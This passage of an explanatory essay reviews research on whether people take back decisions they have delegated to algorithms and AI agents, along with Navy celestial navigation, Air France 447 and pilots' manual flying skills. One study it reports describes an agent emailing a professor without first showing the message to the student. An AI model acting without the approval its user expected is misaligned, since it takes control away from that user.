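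Robo-advisers, which use an algorithm to choose and manage investments, have existed long enough for researchers to follow customers for several years. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied about 55,000 customers of a Vanguard service between 2014 and 2018 in *Algorithm Aversion* (2023). An algorithm ran each portfolio, while a human adviser explained it and helped with matters such as estate planning. The customers had all managed their own investments before, so going back should have been fairly easy.

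Few of the clients left the service. The researchers divided the human advisers into those who were better and worse at keeping clients. After three years, 90.6 per cent of the better advisers' clients were still using the service, compared with 86.8 per cent of the others'. Clients got whichever adviser was free for an introductory call, so the difference probably came from the advisers rather than from the kind of client they attracted.

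The human advisers mattered most when markets fell. Clients of the less effective advisers were 37 per cent more likely to quit in the month after a fall than in other months, compared with about 5 per cent for clients of the more effective ones. Yet the advisers had almost no influence on how the algorithm invested. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that the more effective advisers met their clients more often in ordinary times, while the others became more active only after losses, when it was too late to persuade many clients to stay.

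Some of the people who quit took back control of their investments. In exit surveys, clients of the less effective advisers were more likely than other advisers' clients to mention wanting to manage their own portfolio. They were also 50 per cent more likely to stay with the company as self-directed investors after quitting. But others may have gone to a different adviser, so the share who took back control within three years was probably below the 9 to 13 per cent who left.

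Among clients of the less effective advisers, the estimated rate of leaving fell from a peak of 6 per cent around the first anniversary to 2.8 per cent after three years. A ratchet would make people less likely to leave the longer they stayed, but the rate could also fall because people who dislike a service tend to leave early. The remaining clients also had a good reason to stay, since the service's clients earned higher returns on average than self-directed investors.

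### When going back takes no effort

Far more people take decisions back when someone asks them to choose again. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports a three-week experiment with 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa. Participants could trade three invented stocks three times a day. They traded alone for one week and spent another with an algorithm that made the decisions in every second round. Then they chose how to trade in the third week.

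Of the 212 people who had just finished their week with the algorithm, only 34.4 per cent kept it, and the rest took the decisions back. For some of the 212, the algorithm only blocked trading, which they might reasonably have found useless. For others, it followed the best possible strategy for this market, but only 41 per cent of those who couldn't override its choices kept it, and 50 per cent of those who could.

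Gaudeul and Giannetti asked everyone who turned down an algorithm for their main reason. Forty per cent liked to keep control, 25 per cent thought the algorithm made their results worse and 18 per cent enjoyed trading. Among those who chose an algorithm, 48 per cent thought it improved their results, and 31 per cent said it freed their time or their mind.

There are several possible reasons why the students went back much more often than Vanguard's customers. Vanguard's customers had signed up voluntarily, while the researchers assigned every student an algorithm, including those who would never have wanted one. The students had to make a choice, so they couldn't stay with the algorithm by doing nothing. A week was also too short to forget how to trade. And the students earned only about €18 each on average, so they could afford to trade for fun, whereas the average Vanguard customer had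 about $758,000 in the service.

The experiment does suggest that many people want control when getting it takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, who chose her agent and would have to work to replace it.

### Services that leave the choice to the investor

People have less to take back if they keep the final choice from the start. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied a robo-adviser for French employee savings plans. The robo-adviser recommends a portfolio and alerts investors when their savings drift too far from it, but they are free to ignore its advice. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?*, the data cover 770 firms and more than 18,000 subscribers from 2016 to 2021.

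Investors who used the service paid more attention to their savings and traded more. So using an algorithm doesn't always make people passive, which is what Feng and colleagues feared would happen to users who merely approve an agent's actions. But more attention doesn't necessarily mean more control, since investors can read every alert and still accept whatever the algorithm recommends.

Investors who want to keep making the decisions themselves may also have to accept worse results, at least if the algorithm advising them is good. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) ran a ten-week experiment in which some people received a robo-adviser's recommendations and others had them carried out by default. Automatic implementation worked significantly better than advice alone.

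### Trust without full delegation

In two small studies from 2026, people saw an AI at work and then said how much control they would want. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 students in Milan seven short videos each, for 392 trials. After each video, the students answered a question about it, saw what they believed was an AI's answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

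Participants chose to check in on 58.7 per cent of trials and to delegate fully on only 12.2 per cent. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept some control 79.3 per cent of the time. This fits the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which people chose to hand over only part of a task in most of their answers.

But the average for high trust combines two very different rates. Students chose full delegation in 12 per cent of trials when their trust was 3, and in 42 per cent when it was 4. If agents improve enough for people to trust them completely, many more people may stop checking.

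The students also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for trust. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22 per cent with each task, which would more than triple them between the first task and the seventh. This might be a very small delegation ratchet, but the students may have been getting tired. The estimate is also imprecise, and no student actually handed over a task.

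In the other study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech did use an agent. They completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and change files. One task was to email a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

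The researchers call this "delegation regret". The students accepted that the agent had done the job competently but regretted that it had acted without their approval. One student had explicitly told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks.

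None of the 20 ruled out using the agent again, but nine said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. If they did, they would take back some kinds of decisions and leave others with the agent. Ruth might react to an embarrassing message in the same way, answering her friends herself but still letting the agent buy her groceries. A study that counted only cancelled subscriptions would miss these partial changes.

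### What draws people back

Some people value making a decision themselves, even when it brings them no other benefit. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could either make a decision that affected their earnings or leave it to a partner. The researchers found the point at which each person was indifferent between the two. They then turned both options into lotteries with the same possible payments and odds, but with no decision to make, and asked participants how much each lottery was worth to them.

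Suppose someone is indifferent between deciding and delegating, but values the lottery based on deciding at $10 and the one based on delegating at $11. She is therefore giving up $1 for the right to decide. Most participants valued that right, which may help explain why so many of the Pisa students turned down a good algorithm.

This preference probably does more to stop people from delegating than to bring them back. If choosing her own funds is worth $50 a year to Ruth, she may never hand the choice to an agent that is only slightly better. But if she does delegate and forgets how to choose, she might need 40 hours to relearn. At $20 an hour, that is $800 of her time, which would take 16 years to make up at $50 a year.

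People may also take decisions back after an algorithm makes mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the human do worse. They called this algorithm aversion. In a 2018 paper, they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In the Pisa experiment, too, algorithms that people could override were more popular.

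In some studies cited by Gaudeul and Giannetti, however, people preferred a machine's advice to a person's. Gaudeul and Giannetti also note that people are more willing to delegate decisions that seem objective. For example, Ruth may let an agent compare insurance prices but not choose a birthday present, even if it is equally good at both.

People can also blame an algorithm for bad luck. In the Pisa market, the best strategy was right only 54.8 per cent of the time, so a good algorithm could easily have a bad week. Among the quarter of participants whose algorithm had the worst results, 25 per cent chose to use it in the third week, compared with 41 per cent of the quarter whose algorithm had the best results. Vanguard's customers likewise left more often when the whole market fell, which wasn't the algorithm's fault.

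So the decisions people take back may not be the ones they should. If Ruth's agent puts her savings of $100,000 in a fund that charges half a percentage point too much, the mistake would cost her $500 a year, and she may not notice for years.

### Common, rare and unmeasured

People often take decisions back when someone asks them to choose and both answers are equally easy, as in Pisa. They also do so when delegation affects their daily budget, as it did for the employees who refused automatic increases in their pension contributions. People who chose a robo-adviser rarely take decisions back, and investors in target-date funds trade even more rarely. Both groups may be content with the service, and its results are hard to judge from month to month.

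There is no evidence either way for most of what Ruth has delegated. None of these studies counted how many people went back to keeping their own calendar, choosing their own doctors or answering their own friends after an agent had done it for a year. They also didn't count people who tried to take a decision back and failed. If Peter had been a Vanguard customer and had given up before closing his account, the data would not have distinguished him from a satisfied client.

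Companies that sell agents could use their own records to count how many of the people who gave an agent a standing permission, such as managing a calendar, withdrew it. They could survey those who did three months later to find out whether they were now doing the job themselves, using another agent or leaving it undone.

To test for a ratchet, a company could ask some randomly chosen users after one month, and others after a year, whether they wanted to keep each permission. Everyone would have to answer, and either answer would take one tap. If fewer people took decisions back after a year, inertia couldn't explain the difference. The company would still have to find out whether people who had delegated for longer were happier with the agent or less able to manage without it.

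## Relearning a skill after automation: celestial navigation and hand flying

Someone who wants to take a decision back, as Peter did, may first have to relearn how to make it. The US Navy and the American aviation regulator have both tried to bring back skills that people had largely left to machines. They wanted sailors and pilots to be able to take over when the machines failed, not to go back to doing the whole job by hand.

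### Navigating by the stars

To find a ship's position by the stars, a navigator measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth that the star was directly above at that moment. A star 50 degrees above the horizon is 40 degrees from overhead. Each degree corresponds to 60 nautical miles, so the ship is somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from the point beneath the star. A second star gives another circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross.

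An error of a sixtieth of a degree shifts a circle by a nautical mile. Even a skilled navigator can therefore place a ship only to within about 1.5 miles, according to Newser's *To Foil Hackers, Naval Academy Looks to the Stars*, while GPS is accurate to within yards.

The US Naval Academy, which trains future officers, dropped celestial navigation in stages. TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching* (2015) says the course ended in 1998. Students were relieved because the calculations were painfully difficult, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Some lessons continued, and the Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), says the academy removed the subject in 2006. The Navy stopped training the fleet in celestial navigation the same year.

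Ocean Navigator reports that the Navy restored celestial navigation training in 2011 for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships. The academy resumed it in the summer of 2015, at the direction of the Navy's most senior officer, and the Navy planned to start training enlisted sailors in autumn 2016.

The main reason was that ships had come to depend on GPS and had no backup. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* warned that attackers can jam or manipulate GPS. Arneson thinks ordinary trouble such as electrical faults is more likely to cause a failure than a cyberattack.

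The academy restored very little of the skill at first. Students got three hours of theory within a longer navigation course, with homework and tests, and Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) reported that they wouldn't become skilled with sextants. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* gives an estimate that learning to use one in the field could fill a whole year of classes. Arneson writes that nearly 600 students came back from summer cruises with a practical understanding of the benefits of celestial navigation, which doesn't necessarily mean they could find their position with it. The academy's sailing team did use it in a race to Bermuda, where crews could rely on GPS for only the first 50 miles.

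In early 2016, an instructor asked 20 students whether they had ever found their position by the stars. One half-heartedly raised her hand and another wavered, according to Michigan Public (2016). The rest had never learned how. The Navy recovered the skill mostly by teaching new people, so its experience is weak evidence of how long Peter would need to relearn his own skill.

### Air France 447

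On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris through storm clouds over the Atlantic while its captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand. One pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. All 228 people on board died.

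French investigators found that the copilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, although their training met the legal requirements. The investigators recommended regular, compulsory exercises in recovering from stalls by hand.

The crash is weak evidence that autopilots make pilots forget how to fly, because these copilots may never have had the skill they needed. The investigators also pointed to the copilots' surprise, to displays that didn't make the problem clear, and to a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid.

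In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000 (France 24, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). Airbus said it would appeal its conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases (Airbus, 2026).

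### What experienced pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills pilots keep. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots from US airlines, averaging nearly 18,000 hours' experience, flew in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers counted significant errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

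The pilots could still handle the aircraft, even though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand using only basic instruments. While approaching the airport area, they missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 when they flew this way. They missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 by hand. Neither difference was statistically significant.

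The pilots did much worse at the thinking that computers normally do for them. Before flight computers, pilots navigated by tuning in to radio beacons and using charts to work out what came next. All 16 had learned this thoroughly, but none still practised it. Without the flight computer, only one finished the route without a significant error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings.

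| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

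The last task resembled the problem on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of all the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure a decline. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since every pilot had once navigated well. A 1971 experiment they cite also found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of the thinking that instrument flying requires. The pilots' trouble with instruments that gave false readings is harder to interpret, because these problems might defeat many pilots who fly by hand every day.

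The evidence is also mixed on whether handling skills last. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a 2010 study of 30 airline pilots who flew using only basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a five-point scale where 4 met the official standard. Yet 80 per cent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. How much people say they practise is therefore a poor guide to whether they could take over.

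If Ruth is like Casner's pilots, she will remember how to log in and buy a fund long after she has lost track of what she owns and what needs doing next. She may also notice that a figure looks odd and still act on it.

She might keep more of her skill by following what the agent does. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They suggest that pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their skills and that those who let their minds drift lose them. But they measured attention and errors in the same session, so pilots who are careful by nature might do better at both. They also warn that it is hard to stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

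### Getting pilots to practise

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sent airlines an alert titled *Manual Flight Operations*. The FAA had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, for instance when their workload was low.

Three years later, the Inspector General's auditors reported that the FAA hadn't checked whether airlines had followed it. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One airline allowed hand flying only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. An examiner also told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a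 test, because they are less likely to make a mistake with it on.

Pilots were also losing places to practise flying by hand. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft can fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, which saves fuel and makes room for more flights. Airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to keep this distance, so pilots can rarely practise at the altitudes where the crew of Air France 447 needed to fly by hand. A change that makes automation work better can, like the closure of a bank branch, remove the chance to do without it.

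In November 2013, the FAA also issued a binding rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, which required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and to fly arrivals and departures by hand. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. They can meet these requirements in simulators, so the rule doesn't guarantee that pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

For ordinary flights, the FAA has continued to rely on advice. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it encouraged pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. This suggests the FAA didn't know how much practice was enough.

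The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) sets the goal that pilots should be able to fly an entire flight by hand, without automated help. It also advises airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence, but it isn't legally binding either. The FAA also funded a survey of how airlines had responded to the 2017 alert. *SAFO Survey for Training* covers policies, training and the data airlines used to judge their changes. The answers could show whether airlines followed the advice, but not whether their pilots fly better.

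Retraining also has to include surprises. In Casner's experiment, pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The auditors describe another study, from 2013, in which the responses pilots learned for predictable emergencies didn't seem to carry over well to unpredictable ones. The 2022 guidance therefore recommends unexpected exercises, such as flying the last 20 miles to the runway by eye alone.

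More encouragingly, Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that complex procedural skills in medicine lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. How fast a skill fades may therefore depend on how people learned it. None of these studies measured how long an experienced pilot takes to regain a faded skill, so we can't use them to choose between the theoretical models of relearning.

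### Who pays for a human fallback

Keeping people in practice is expensive, and the benefit may never come. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI does a job better than its worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do it alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to involve her in. Involving her more reduces output today, because the AI is better, but maintains the skill she will need when the AI fails.

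In the model, she keeps her skill at the same level if her involvement, from 0 to 1, equals

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the probability that the AI fails, *φ* is how fast she learns and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. More reliable AI makes *π* smaller, so she has to be more involved to avoid losing skill. The table uses two of the paper's illustrative values, 0.5 for *φ* and 0.3 for *γ*. The last column compares a worker who can complete half of the tasks alone with one who can complete 30 per cent.

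| How often the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep her skill | Extra tasks the better worker completes, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 90 |
| 10% | 86% | 20 |
| 1% | 98% | 2 |

As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less and she has fewer chances to practise working alone, which is the irony Bainbridge described. Simulators are useful because they let a pilot practise flying with blocked airspeed probes every year, even if the probes on her real aircraft never fail.

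A firm that counts only completed tasks will stop paying for practice once the AI fails rarely enough. With the paper's illustrative values and a constant failure rate, that threshold is about 14 per cent. Autopilots fail far less often than that, but a failure the pilots can't handle may destroy the aircraft. If an unhandled failure cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary task, practice would be worth paying for even if the AI failed only once in 5,700 tasks.

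Firms also have a reason to let someone else pay for training, because a pilot who flies well by hand can take that skill to another airline. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that workers pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. In their own model, if workers care little about the skills a job builds, firms invest less because workers can leave. If workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering more practice, but mostly to those who are already nearly as good as the AI.

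A binding rule reduces this problem because no airline can then undercut its rivals by training its pilots less. The threat of punishment probably adds little, at least if €225,000 is the most a company has to pay after a crash that killed 228 people.

Ruth is both the firm and the worker. She puts in all the practice herself and keeps the whole benefit, so she needn't worry about a rival taking her skill. But she may still decide that practice isn't worth it. If being able to take over would save her $2,000 once every 20 years, it is worth $100 a year to her, which is five hours of practice a year at $20 an hour. That might be enough to keep up her knowledge of funds, but probably not to learn tax law.

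### What Ruth has, and what she lacks

The Navy could restart its course because other people had kept the knowledge. According to ExecutiveGov, an instructor named Timothy Tisch offered the academy his teaching materials, and a standard textbook was still available. A retired captain had started a foundation to keep in touch with the remaining experts. Ruth can learn general skills by reading books about investing or asking the agent to explain bonds, but no textbook explains why her own savings are arranged as they are.

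The Navy and the FAA could also order people to practise, and orders seem to matter. The Navy made celestial navigation a required skill for officers, which should help it survive changes of leadership. The FAA had only recommended hand flying, and the auditors found that some airlines discouraged it. Nobody can order Ruth to practise choosing funds. She could tell her agent not to invest until she has chosen a fund herself, but she could cancel that instruction as soon as she was busy.

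Danger was easier to see at sea and in the air. A warship that loses GPS in mid-ocean has an obvious problem, and plane crashes lead to investigations. If Ruth's agent gradually chooses worse funds, she may get no such warning. A short outage could help her if it showed her what she can no longer do.

Navigators and pilots can also measure how well they are doing. A student navigator can compare a position calculated from the stars with the GPS position, and a flight simulator records every missed altitude. Ruth could choose a fund before seeing the agent's choice and then compare the fees. She would find it harder to test how well she answers her friends, because agreeing with the agent wouldn't prove that she was right.

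Even if Ruth managed all this, she would have restored a backup ability without yet taking back any decision. Navy ships still rely on GPS, and FAA officials estimate that pilots use automation 90 per cent of the time. Similarly, if Ruth chose her own funds every January for practice and left the rest of the year to her agent, she would still be delegating. But she would be more likely to notice a bad fund and would have less to relearn if she ever wanted to manage her savings herself.
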